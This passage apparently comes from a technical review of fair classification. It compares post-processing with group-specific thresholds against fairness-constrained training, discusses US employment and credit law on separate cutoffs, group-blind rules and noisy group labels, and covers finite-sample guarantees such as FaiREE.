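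Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, training has to take fairness into account. Their own method trains under an approximate fairness constraint but still corrects the result by post-processing it on additional data. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no classifier directly is computationally hard.

### The comparison on tabular data

Cruz and Hardt tested whether such failures occur in real data. They used four ordinary kinds of model: gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees), random forests, neural networks and logistic regression. They combined these with five fairness methods. Two of the methods correct the data, either by re-encoding people's features to hide the group or by removing the features' correlation with it. The other three build the constraint into training. Including the four ordinary models, this gave 20 combinations, and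 they trained 50 versions of each with different settings.

They did this for five census tasks, which predict income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. They ran each task once with four racial groups and once with the two largest. They also used a medical survey to predict who will use health services at least ten times in a year. That makes 11 settings and 11,000 models. The census tasks used the 60/20/20 split, while the medical survey, with only 49,075 rows, used a different one.

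Their design corrects two errors that had made post-processing look worse in earlier studies. One is comparing rules that allow different amounts of violation. For example, a vendor might offer a model trained for fairness that has 74.5% accuracy and an equalized odds violation of 0.05. The lender's own rule, which allows no violation, has 73.3% accuracy, so the vendor's model looks 1.2 points better. If the lender's rule is also allowed a violation of 0.05, its accuracy rises to 74.3% and the gap shrinks to 0.2 points.

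The other error is comparing methods that start from different base models. The vendor's remaining lead of 0.2 points may come from better scores rather than from how the vendor achieved fairness. To check, Cruz and Hardt use "unprocessing", which drops the constraint from the finished model and chooses the most accurate threshold for each group. If the vendor's model then reaches 75.4% accuracy, against 75.0% for the lender's, its scores were better to begin with, and the lender could buy them and set its own thresholds. Unprocessing hardly changes a model trained without a constraint, because its scores are roughly calibrated and the most accurate threshold is about the same in every group.

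For each dataset, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate on the fitting set, ignoring fairness. They then set group thresholds on that model for a range of tolerances, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on the test set. In all 11 settings, the thresholds on the single best model matched or beat every other method at every level of violation, within 95% confidence intervals.

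Fairness methods produced the most accurate model after unprocessing on three of the five census tasks with four groups. The paper suggests that these methods may gain from the extra computing time they use, or may help a model to generalise. Someone choosing a model should therefore include fairness-trained models among the candidates, pick the one with the most accurate scores, and then set the thresholds. The methods that correct the data mostly did poorly on their own. Re-encoding the features could make the violation small, but it greatly reduced accuracy.

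Setting thresholds is also faster. Two of the three training methods took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary training, while the linear programme that finds the thresholds usually took a few seconds. The violations of models trained under a constraint also varied widely.

The result has limits. "Matched" means that the confidence intervals do not show a difference between the methods. This is strong evidence that they perform similarly on census tasks with more than 100,000 test records, but weaker evidence on the medical survey, where the intervals were wide. Cruz and Hardt point out that scores may be further from ideal on small datasets. They tested only methods with usable public code, and only on tabular data, where gradient boosting probably comes close to the ideal score.

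### Several constraints at once

Cruz and Hardt imposed only equalized odds. Jiang and Dobriban added demographic parity and predictive parity, with a tolerance of 0.05 for each constraint. On census income data with five groups, they averaged the results over 50 random splits:

| Rule | Accuracy | Approval gap | TPR gap | FPR gap | Predictive value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
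| Demographic parity only | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Equalized odds only | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Imposing a single constraint lowers accuracy by about one point but widens the gap in positive predictive value. Closing all the gaps lowers accuracy by ten points. On the COMPAS data, accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.61.

Better fitting would not recover much of this loss. The most accurate rule that could be derived from the same scores, even when chosen on the test data itself, reached an accuracy of only 0.69 on the income data and 0.62 on COMPAS. The experiment compared only post-processing methods, so it does not show whether retraining could do better when there are several constraints.

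They report that their method intervenes in 3% of decisions on the income data and 6% on COMPAS. These figures count the decisions that the method flips at random after setting group thresholds, so the share of decisions that differ from the original model's is probably higher.

### Images and text

Imposing the constraint during training is difficult with large neural networks because they often fit their training data perfectly. Every group then has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 on those data, so training has no gap between groups to correct, and the gap appears only when the model is applied to new people.

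*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a decision tree can meet a fairness constraint on its training data and violate it on test data. On census income data, constraining the training left no gap in true positive rate on the training set but a gap of 8.8 percentage points on the test set. Group thresholds chosen on held-out data left a gap of 1.1 points, with the same accuracy of 81%.

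They then compared group thresholds with retraining on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise attributes such as earrings equally well in men and women. For attributes that depend on gender, an ordinary network was 86.7% accurate and had a TPR gap of 26.4 points. Group thresholds cut the gap to 3.9 points, with 85.8% accuracy. The best retraining method, which shares one network but learns a separate output for each sex, had a gap of 6.5 points and 85.6% accuracy. Adversarial training, which penalises the network when its features reveal a person's sex, left a gap of 25.0 points. All these methods used the same network design and training set-up, so differences between base models matter less here than in most comparisons.

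Results on text are less one-sided. Delaney and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to detect hate speech on Twitter and toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset. A positive decision means flagging a post. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent and the TPR gap in percentage points. The gap is between men and women on Twitter and between religions on Jigsaw.

| Method | Twitter: balanced accuracy | Twitter: gap | Jigsaw: balanced accuracy | Jigsaw: gap |
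|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.2 | 21.4 | 74.8 | 7.3 |
| Data: swap words such as "he" and "she" | 64.4 | 16.0 | 73.8 | 9.0 |
| Data: resample small groups | 62.1 | 19.1 | 73.7 | 9.7 |
| Training: penalty on approval gap | 61.7 | 17.9 | 69.2 | 3.7 |
| Training: penalty on TPR gap | 59.6 | 13.2 | 68.8 | 4.6 |
| Thresholds, tuned for accuracy | 60.7 | 8.5 | 60.5 | 2.4 |
| Thresholds, tuned for balanced accuracy | 71.2 | 7.3 | 74.2 | 4.8 |
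| Thresholds, tuned for F1 | 69.1 | 2.1 | 69.5 | 3.8 |

F1 combines the TPR with the share of flagged posts that are toxic. On Twitter, every version of the thresholds has a smaller gap than every other method. On Jigsaw, the penalty on the approval gap does about as well as the thresholds tuned for F1, and both kinds of data correction leave a larger gap than no correction.

The thresholds had to keep the gap under 5 points on the fitting set, but two of the three versions exceeded that limit on the Twitter test set. The method estimates each person's group from the text, and using the true groups instead did not reliably improve the results. Delaney and colleagues attribute most of the problem to the small number of positive examples.

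Xian and colleagues also used BERT, to predict people's occupations from short biographies. Their thresholds reduced the demographic parity violation more than a rival post-processing method did, and gave a better tradeoff between fairness and accuracy. Neither experiment is strong evidence about classifiers built on today's much larger language models.

### Training a model for its thresholds

The clearest challenge to plain thresholds is *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026), which keeps the thresholds but changes the training. The method is meant to let a company change its fairness tolerance after training, for instance when a regulator tightens a rule. Group thresholds already allow this, but the resulting trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on how the scores are distributed.

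The strictest thresholds make the approval rates exactly equal. When the company relaxes the constraint, the thresholds move back towards 0.5 and some decisions change. Each changed decision for a person with true probability p raises expected accuracy by |2p − 1|, which is 0.2 for a person at 0.4. The decisions for people closest to the strictest threshold change first and add the most accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore train the network to move scores between 0.5 and the strictest threshold closer to that threshold, while still predicting well. A small relaxation then recovers more accuracy.

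They tested demographic parity between two groups on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and two tables, the Adult census data and COMPAS. They summarise each method's whole trade-off curve by the area it covers on a plot of accuracy against violation, where larger is better:

| Data | Plain thresholds | Best retraining method | Training for thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.820 |
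| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.888 | 0.858 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.755 | 0.801 |
| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.841 | 0.816 |

Retraining beats plain thresholds on three of the four datasets, which goes against Cruz and Hardt's result. The difference is clearest on UTKFace, where the standard deviation over five runs is about 0.02 for both methods. On COMPAS the difference is about as large as the standard deviations, so it may be chance. On a second measure, which penalises methods for bad trade-offs at some settings, thresholds matched or beat every retraining method on all four datasets. The comparison uses each method's classifiers as trained, so part of the retraining methods' lead may come from better scores, an effect that unprocessing would reveal.

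A simpler combination has done less well. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) describes training with a fairness method until the violation falls to a set level, such as 0.10 or 0.05 for demographic parity, and then post-processing the result. On Brazilian school exam data and census income data, this occasionally gave a slight improvement, but the results generally fell between those of the two methods used separately. This is possibly because training towards a small violation can discard information that the thresholds need, whereas Sakata and Fukuchi shape the scores specifically for the thresholds.

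## What if group membership may not be used when decisions are made?

Separate thresholds work only if the decision maker knows each applicant's group and may act on it. US law mostly forbids employers and lenders from using race or sex in this way, and many lenders do not hold the data. They could still narrow a gap with a group-blind rule, which relies on other features correlated with group membership. How much accuracy they lose depends on how strong the correlation is.

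### Employment law bans separate cutoffs

In 1991, Congress amended Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to outlaw group-specific thresholds on employment tests. Clause 2000e-2(l), in the text published by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, forbids employers to change applicants' test results, or to set "different cutoff scores" for them, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin; it does not mention age.

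Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which an agency converted each applicant's test score into a percentile among applicants of the same race. Applying a single cutoff to those percentiles is the lender's demographic parity rule. *Issues in Equity and Law* reports that the US Departments of Labor and Justice had reached opposite conclusions about whether the practice was legal and fair.

Under other clauses of Title VII, an employer whose test screens out one group disproportionately must show that the test is job related and consistent with business necessity. It may also be liable if it refuses an alternative practice that would do less harm. Suppose the lender's scores came from a hiring test. The employer might have to justify approving 60% of group A and 30% of group B, but it could not close the gap by lowering the threshold for group B alone. It could lower the threshold to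 0.4 for everyone, which would reduce the TPR gap from 0.251 to 0.072 but lower accuracy from 75% to 70.6%, or it could look for a better test.

An employer might argue that a score computed from a CV is not a "test", but another clause makes it unlawful for race or sex to be even one motivating factor in an employment practice.

### Credit law after April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in any part of a credit transaction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applies the Act through Regulation B, which it amended in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Under the official commentary, age is the only protected trait that a statistical credit score may use, and it may not count against elderly applicants. A lower threshold for one race would also give two applicants with the same score different decisions because of their race, which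 is direct discrimination under the Act.

The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and two of them matter here. The first concerns disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be unlawful because of its unequal effects unless the lender can justify it. Regulation B had recognised the doctrine since 1977, but the new text states that the Act does not provide for it. The CFPB reasons that the Supreme Court finds this liability in statutes that refer to the consequences of actions, as the employment and housing laws do, and that the credit statute has no such wording. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which said courts were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015.

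The second change restricts special purpose credit programmes, which Congress exempted from the ban on discrimination so that lenders could meet special social needs. A programme for members of group B who score 0.4 would in effect give that group a lower threshold. Under the old rule, a for-profit lender could limit such a programme to one race if it had a written plan and the people concerned would probably be refused credit, or offered worse terms, under its usual standards. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. In August 2026 seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programmes (Volkova 2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*).

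### The legal dispute

Lawyers who defend race-conscious lending rely on the exemption that Congress wrote into the credit statute. In October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the CFPB's rule changes. They argue that special purpose programmes address documented disparities, including higher rates of mortgage refusal for applicants of colour regardless of credit score, income or loan size (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Theirs was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

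The CFPB answers that Congress left the standards for these programmes to the regulator. According to a 1976 conference report that it cites, the exemption was meant for cases where people would otherwise "effectively be denied credit". The CFPB also argues that liability for unequal effects pushes lenders to consider the traits that the Act tells them to ignore. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar argument against a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey, claiming that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

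The two sides disagree about whether a ban on discrimination forbids considering race in order to undo a disadvantage. Defenders can cite an explicit exemption for special purpose programmes, but they have no equivalent for a lender that builds two thresholds into its ordinary credit model. The courts have not settled the matter, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether they will accept the bureau's reading.

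European data protection law generally bars the processing of sensitive data such as race, religion or health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring and hiring tools, where they strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and developers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. This helps developers fit and test thresholds, but it does not authorise a rule that treats applicants differently by race.

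### The best rule that does not use the group

A group-blind rule can use groups while the lender fits it, as long as it works without them afterwards. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, derive the most accurate rule of this kind for two groups. For equal opportunity, it approves a person with features x when

η(x) > 1 / (2 − λ · [ρ₁(x)/p₁ − ρ₂(x)/p₂])

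Here η(x) is the probability of a positive outcome given the features. ρ₁(x) and ρ₂(x) are the probabilities that someone with these features and a positive outcome belongs to group 1 or group 2. p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the whole population who belong to each group and have a positive outcome. For the lender, these are 0.440 and 0.074. λ (lambda) sets the strength of the correction, and the lender picks the smallest value that brings the violation within the tolerance.

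With λ = 0 the threshold is 0.5 for everyone. As λ grows, the threshold falls for people whose features suggest the disadvantaged group and rises for people whose features suggest the other group. It stays at 0.5 where the two fractions in the bracket are equal, because the features then point to neither group. On a plot of the features, the line between approval and refusal bends according to how well they indicate the group. If the group is known, each ρ is 0 or 1, and the formula reduces to one threshold per group.

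Suppose the lender also knows whether applicants live in the north or the south of a city. 90% of group B and 10% of group A live in the south, and location doesn't help predict repayment once score and group are known. Among applicants who score 0.4, 77% of those in the south and 4% of those in the north belong to group B. To meet equal opportunity exactly, the lender needs λ = 0.05, which gives people with that score a threshold of 0.40 in the south and 0.52 in the north. Applicants with that score in the south are exactly at their threshold, so the lender approves 90.4% of them at random.

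Overall accuracy is 73.7%, compared with 74.1% when the lender can use group membership. But the benefits are less well targeted. Of the 60 group B applicants per 1,000 who score 0.4, the 6 who live in the north do not benefit from the lower threshold, while 16 group A applicants do because they live in the south.

This rule avoids the problem of missing group data, but it may not be lawful for a US lender either. Under the amended commentary, neutral criteria still count as discrimination if they act as proxies for protected traits and the lender designs or applies them to advantage or disadvantage people because of those traits. A lower threshold for the south, chosen to raise group B's TPR, seems to fit that description.

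### Why the cost rises when the group is hard to predict

The weaker the hints, the more people the lender has to treat differently to close the same gap. This table shows exact equal opportunity with different information:

| What the lender can use | λ | How decisions change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and group | 0.04 | Approves 77% of group B at 0.4 | 74.1% |
| Score and area, 90% reliable | 0.05 | Approves 90% of the south at 0.4 | 73.7% |
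| Score and area, 70% reliable | 0.27 | Approves all of the south at 0.4, refuses 51% of the north at 0.6 | 71.4% |
| Score only | 0.84 | Approves everyone at 0.4, refuses 29% at 0.9 | 64.6% |

In the last row, the lender can infer an applicant's group only from the score. People with a score of 0.9 are mostly from group A, so the lender closes the gap by rejecting some of its safest applicants. λ is the marginal loss of accuracy from tightening the constraint, so at λ = 0.84, closing the last percentage point of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.84 points.

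Hou and Zhang prove that λ can never exceed 1/α, where α is the tolerance. When the group is known, λ also cannot exceed the share of the population who belong to the better-off group and have a positive outcome, however small the tolerance. For the lender that limit is 0.44. At that value the formula puts group A's threshold at 1, so the lender approves nobody in group A and no gap in group A's favour can remain. When the group is unknown, there is no such limit. For any tolerance, some populations have a λ of the order of 1/α, so halving the tolerance can double λ.

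A large λ also magnifies mistakes in the estimates. Hou and Zhang show that a fitted rule's extra error, compared with the best fair rule of its type, is at most of the order of

λ · √(log(1/δ)/n) + e₁^(1+γ) + (λ · e₂)^(1+γ)

Here n is the size of the fitting set and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the tolerance. The errors in the estimated outcome probability and in the estimated correction (the bracket times η) are e₁ and e₂, and γ is larger when fewer people are near the decision boundary. A group-blind lender has to estimate group membership, which adds to e₂, and λ then multiplies the result. They also prove that no method that reliably meets the tolerance can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. If the tolerance is too tight for the amount of data, a group-blind rule may predict little better than a useless one.

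They simulated a population with five features, in which 30% of people were in the smaller group. In each of 100 runs they trained on 1,000 people, fitted the correction on another 1,000 and tested on 5,000. The table gives error rates, with those of the best possible fair rule for comparison:

| Tolerance | Group known: fitted | Group known: best possible | Group-blind: fitted | Group-blind: best possible |
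|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 17.0% | 15.5% | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| 0.14 | 17.5% | 15.7% | 28.6% | 23.5% |
| 0.08 | 18.3% | 16.1% | 31.2% | 26.3% |

Tightening the tolerance from 0.20 to 0.08 added 1.3 points of error when the rule used the group and 5.9 points when it did not. The two rules differ in error at a given tolerance partly because the group also helps predict the outcome in this population.

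On the Adult census data, where the task is to predict an income above $50,000 and the groups are men and women, ignoring group membership did not measurably raise the error. The error was 15.0% or 15.1% at every tolerance from 0.04 to 0.10, whether or not the rule used group membership. The constraint itself barely raised the error on these data, so blindness had little increase to magnify. The 14 other features, which include marital status, probably also reveal much about a person's sex. Each lender therefore has to measure on its own data how much blindness raises the error.

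### When the recorded groups are wrong

Group records are often wrong or missing. Mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race and sex, but Regulation B stops lenders from asking about them for most other consumer loans. Analysts then infer the group, for example from surnames and addresses, and sometimes guess wrong.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, asked whether post-processing with wrong labels could make a classifier less fair than leaving it alone. They studied Hardt and colleagues' simpler construction, which starts from yes-or-no decisions. The labels are wrong in the fitting set, but the true group is available at decision time. They proved that neither the TPR gap nor the FPR gap can grow if two conditions hold:

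- Among people with the same true group and the same outcome, mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the classifier's decisions.
- For each outcome, the shares of the two groups with wrong labels add up to no more than 100%, and neither share is 100%.

As the labels improve, the largest possible remaining gap shrinks to zero. Both conditions are necessary, because Awasthi and colleagues found cases where a moderate violation of the first, or a tiny violation of the second, made the gap larger.

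Wrong group labels mix the groups, so the classifier looks fairer than it is and the method corrects it too little. Suppose 10% of the lender's labels are wrong in each group. Group A is so much larger that 40% of the repayers labelled B actually belong to A. The TPR gap measured on the fitting set is then 0.146, but the true gap is 0.251. If the lender fits its equal opportunity rule to these labels but applies it to the true groups, it approves 58% of group B at 0.4 instead of 77%, and a gap of 0.063 remains.

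Correcting too little usually keeps the classifier more accurate. Awasthi and colleagues proved that using wrong group labels never gives a higher error than using the true ones if three conditions hold: the four combinations of group and outcome are equally common, the same share of labels, at most half, is wrong in each combination, and the classifier does better than chance in both groups. They found small exceptions in other cases.

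They also tested the method on drug-use records from 1,885 people. They predicted gender from two personality scores, and 40% of the predictions were wrong. For amphetamines, post-processing with the predicted gender reduced the gap among users from 8.5 to 7.6 points and among non-users from 10.6 to 6.5. For cannabis, the gap among non-users rose from 5.2 to 7.3 points. They attribute the rise to the small sample, since using the correct gender also increased that gap.

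The first condition is the main concern in practice. When Awasthi and colleagues changed group labels only for people the classifier had misclassified, the gap on the Adult data grew sharply even at moderate error rates. Group labels inferred from surnames may satisfy the condition when the score depends on income. Labels inferred from addresses are riskier, because where people live is related to their income and so to their scores.

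The result also assumes that the true group is available at decision time. Awasthi and colleagues give hiring as an example, but hiring is where US law most clearly bars different cutoffs. They left open what happens when the group labels are wrong at both stages. If the lender treats area as the group throughout, it approves 58% of people in the south who score 0.4. Its records then show equal TPRs in north and south, but the true TPR gap between groups A and B is 0.090.

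If the fitting set included the true groups, the lender would learn how much to rely on the area and would approve 90.4% of the same people, which closes the gap. True group labels do not always help this much, as Delaney and colleagues found with hate speech. These labels are also hard for US lenders to get. Regulation B lets lenders collect otherwise forbidden information to test their own compliance, but not to evaluate applicants, and it is unclear whether fitting a new decision rule would count as testing.

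## How much of the fairness fitted on one sample carries over to new people?

The lender's rules so far treated its table as the true population, but a real lender chooses its thresholds on a sample, the fitting set. Even with correct group labels, making two rates equal in the fitting set leaves some gap among new applicants, because they differ from the sample by chance. The size of that gap depends mostly on how many people from the smaller group are in the fitting set.

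### The gap that remains after fitting

Suppose the lender fits equal opportunity on 1,000 applicants, including 440 repayers from group A and 74 from group B. On average, 42 of the 74 score 0.6 or 0.9, 24 score 0.4 and 8 score 0.1. If the sample has exactly these counts, the lender finds the right rule, which approves 77.3% of group B applicants who score 0.4. Another sample might by chance have three more repayers at 0.6 or 0.9 and three fewer at 0.1, making the counts 45, 24 and 5. To match group A's TPR of 0.818 on that sample, the lender approves only 64.8% of group B applicants who score 0.4. The gap in the sample is then zero, but the TPR among all of group B's repayers is 0.778, so the true gap is 0.041.

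Over many fitting sets, the standard deviation of the true gap is approximately

√(v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B) = √(0.149/440 + 0.092/74) = 0.040

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of repayers, and v_A and v_B are the variances of the approval probability among those repayers. That probability is 1 or 0 in group A, and 1, 0.773 or 0 in group B. Group B's 74 repayers account for almost four fifths of the total variance. With a standard deviation of 0.040, the true gap exceeds a tolerance of 0.05 about one time in five. If the lender fits the thresholds on 5,000 applicants, the standard deviation falls to 0.018 and the gap exceeds 0.05 about one time in 200.

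A lender that uses its full tolerance of 0.05 to preserve accuracy runs a much larger risk of exceeding it on new people. When the fitted gap is exactly 0.05, the true gap is about as likely to be above 0.05 as below it.

Fitting thresholds can also widen a gap that was already small. After fitting on 1,000 applicants, the remaining gap averages 0.032 in absolute value, so fitting would usually widen an original gap smaller than that. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to eight prediction tasks. In three of the four cases where the original demographic parity gap was below 0.05, the thresholds widened it. For loans to agricultural businesses, one model's gap grew from 0.009 to 0.031. Chance explains only part of this, because the tool also switched the objective to balanced accuracy, which raised the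 share of predicted defaults from about 2% to between 16% and 19%.

For demographic parity, Xian and colleagues prove that a fitted rule exceeds its tolerance by at most on the order of 1/√(n·w), where n is the size of the fitting set and w is the smallest group's share of it. Their own rules never quite reached a gap of zero, especially with five racial groups and five income bands. They suspect the main reason was too little data.

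### Why the score's distribution does not matter

Suppose the scores are continuous, so that no two people tie. A repayer's position is the share of all repayers in their group who score lower. For a repayer drawn at random, this position is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of scores. If the lender sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score among its n repayers, the threshold's position is the k-th smallest of n such random numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. The true TPR is the share of repayers above the threshold, so it follows a Beta(n − k + 1, k) distribution.

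For example, a threshold at the 14th lowest of 74 scores approves 60 of the 74 repayers, an observed TPR of 0.811. The true TPR has a mean of 0.813 and a standard deviation of 0.045. The lender can calculate both figures without knowing how the scores are distributed or how good the model is.

The lender's four scores produce many ties. Denis, Elie and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification*, break ties by adding a small random number to each score before setting the thresholds. For group B, this amounts to tossing a coin for everyone who scores 0.4.

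### FaiREE: keep only the thresholds that are probably fair

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, turn the Beta distribution into a fitting method. The user picks a tolerance α and an accepted chance δ of exceeding it. For equal opportunity the method then has three steps:

1. Score everybody in the fitting set and sort the scores within each combination of group and outcome.
2. Consider pairs of thresholds, one from each group's sorted repayer scores. For each pair, use the two Beta distributions to calculate the chance that the true TPR gap exceeds α, and keep the pair only if that chance is at most δ.
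3. Estimate the error rate of each remaining pair and choose the lowest.

With too few repayers, no pair survives the second step. The minimum follows from the strictest possible pair, which sets each group's threshold at the highest score among its n repayers. A group's true TPR then exceeds α only if none of its n repayers came from the top α of the group, which has a probability of (1 − α)ⁿ. The gap can exceed α only if at least one group's TPR does, so the chance of that is at most 2(1 − α)ⁿ. This is no more than δ when

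n ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 0.05, equal opportunity requires at least 72 repayers in each group. Equalized odds constrains four rates, so δ/4 replaces δ/2, which raises the minimum to 86 people in each combination of group and outcome. The lender's 74 repayers in group B are enough for equal opportunity but not for equalized odds. Demographic parity requires at least 72 people per group, whatever their outcomes.

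These minimums are much less useful than they look, because the pair in the derivation approves almost nobody. With 74 repayers in group B and ties broken, the only pairs that pass at 0.05 give both groups a TPR above about 0.95 or below about 0.05. The best of them approves most of group B's applicants at 0.1 and is about 67% accurate, compared with 74.1% for the exact rule. The lender would need roughly 3,600 applicants before a pair with a TPR near 0.818 could pass.

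Choosing the most accurate of M pairs also weakens the guarantee. Each pair has a chance of up to δ of being unfair, so for the chosen pair the chance could be as high as M·δ. Li and colleagues therefore divide δ by M in the guarantee for the final rule. With 100 pairs and an overall chance of 5%, the minimum rises from 72 to 162 repayers per group.

*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves a related limit for learning in general from finite samples. Without assumptions about the problem, no training method can consistently avoid unequal performance between groups, even if a perfectly accurate rule exists. This happens because small groups supply too few examples. FaiREE can still guarantee a small TPR gap because it may sacrifice accuracy to get one.

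Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes, a plug-in method that puts estimates from the sample into the formula for the best fair thresholds and makes no allowance for chance. They simulated samples of 1,000 people with 60 features, some from heavy-tailed distributions. The table gives the 95th percentile of the TPR gap, which should not exceed the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Plug-in: gap | Plug-in: accuracy | FaiREE: gap | FaiREE: accuracy |
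|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.265 | 66.3% | 0.073 | 62.1% |
| 0.12 | 0.297 | 65.6% | 0.115 | 65.7% |
| 0.16 | 0.316 | 64.6% | 0.157 | 66.9% |

FaiREE kept within the tolerance every time. It lost 4.2 points of accuracy at the tightest tolerance and nothing at the other two.

On the Adult census data (45,222 records), FaiREE controlled the gap with little loss of accuracy. At a tolerance of 0.07, the 95th percentile of the gap was 0.140 for the plug-in method and 0.065 for FaiREE, with accuracies of 84.7% and 84.5%. However, FaiREE's version for equalized odds had an accuracy of only 51.2% at that tolerance, against 84.5% at 0.10. Its average TPR gap at 0.07 was 0.002, which suggests that the only rules that met the constraint treated nearly everyone alike.

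### Aiming below the tolerance

Hou and Zhang protect against chance by fitting a smaller gap than the one they are willing to accept. Their method picks the weakest correction that brings the gap on the fitting set down to α − ε. For equal opportunity,

ε = (72 · √(2 log 4e²) + √(½ log(4/δ))) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people with a positive outcome in the two groups. They prove that the true gap is then at most α with a probability of at least 1 − δ, for any score and any population, as long as α is at least 2ε. (A group-blind rule needs a little more room.)

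The constants make this version of the guarantee unusable in practice. With δ = 0.05, ε stays above 1, the largest gap possible, until each group has about 143,000 repayers. For a tolerance of 0.05, each group would need more than 200 million repayers. Hou and Zhang say they did not look for the smallest possible ε. They wanted to show that ε shrinks with the square root of the sample size and does not depend on the population.

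In their experiments they use √(log(1/δ)/n) instead, where n counts the positive outcomes in both groups together. For the lender's 514 repayers this is 0.076, which already exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. The smaller term worked well in their simulation when the group was known. The 95th percentile of the gap was 0.078 at a tolerance of 0.08, and it went over at only one of five tolerances, with 0.179 against 0.17. On the Adult data it went over at all four:

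| Tolerance | Average gap | 95th percentile of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.060 |
| 0.06 | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| 0.08 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| 0.10 | 0.069 | 0.124 |

Pooling the two groups' positive outcomes probably contributes to this, because most of the error comes from the smaller group. The test set adds its own sampling error, so the true gaps may have exceeded the tolerance less often than the measured gaps did.

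Seldonian algorithms, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in *Science* in 2019, return a rule only if it passes a safety test. The user sets a constraint and an accepted chance of breaking it. The algorithm picks a candidate rule on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test cannot show with enough confidence that the candidate meets the constraint, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. Li and colleagues place FaiREE in the same family because it also narrows a set of candidates before selecting one. If the lender held back half of its 1,000 applicants for the safety test, about 37 of them would be repayers from group B. The margin of error on the TPR gap would be over 0.1, so at a tolerance of 0.05 the algorithm would never return a rule.

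### Separate data for fitting and for reporting

Fitted thresholds produce a gap of zero on the fitting set whether the true gap is 0.00 or 0.08, so the lender has to measure the violation on separate data. Jiang and Dobriban report the gaps on their fitting data separately. On that data, the method meets the tolerance by design, or comes as close as possible when no rule can meet it.

Fitting on the training data is worse still. Narla first set thresholds on the same records that had trained the models, as Fairlearn's documented examples do. Random forests fit such records almost perfectly. Their training accuracy was 1.000 on a set of 395 students' maths results and 0.996 on a medical survey, so the scores in the fitting step were far more extreme than the scores of new people. Narla then repeated the fitting on a quarter of the training records that the forests had not seen:

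| Data | Gap without correction | Thresholds from training records | Thresholds from held-out records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student maths results, by sex | 0.235 | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Medical survey, by race | 0.086–0.089 | 0.253 | 0.037 |

Setting the thresholds on the training records made the demographic parity gap larger than it was with no correction. A gap of 0.007 among so few students is partly due to chance, but the direction is the same on the medical survey, which has 15,830 records. Logistic regression and gradient boosting fit their training records less closely, and for them held-out thresholds reduced the gap less than thresholds set on the training records did. Holding data back leaves fewer records for each step, which hurt these models' results more than reusing the training records did.

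A test set gives an unbiased but noisy measurement of the TPR gap. If the lender tests its fitted rule on another 1,000 applicants, the measured gap varies around the true gap with a standard deviation of 0.048. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) show the same effect on standard datasets in *From Fragile to Certified*. They trained a model once and measured its fairness on repeated samples of 1,000 records, and the results varied widely.

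### Choosing a model by its test results

This noise becomes a bias when the lender uses the test set to choose a rule. Suppose 20 vendors each offer a rule with a true TPR gap of 0.10. On the lender's 1,000 test applicants, each rule has an 18% chance of showing a gap below 0.05. If the measurement errors were independent, there would be a 98% chance that at least one rule did so. The lender would buy that rule and report a gap under 0.05, although the true gap is 0.10. The errors are partly correlated because every rule is tested on the same applicants, so the real chance is lower than 98%, but it is still well above 18%.

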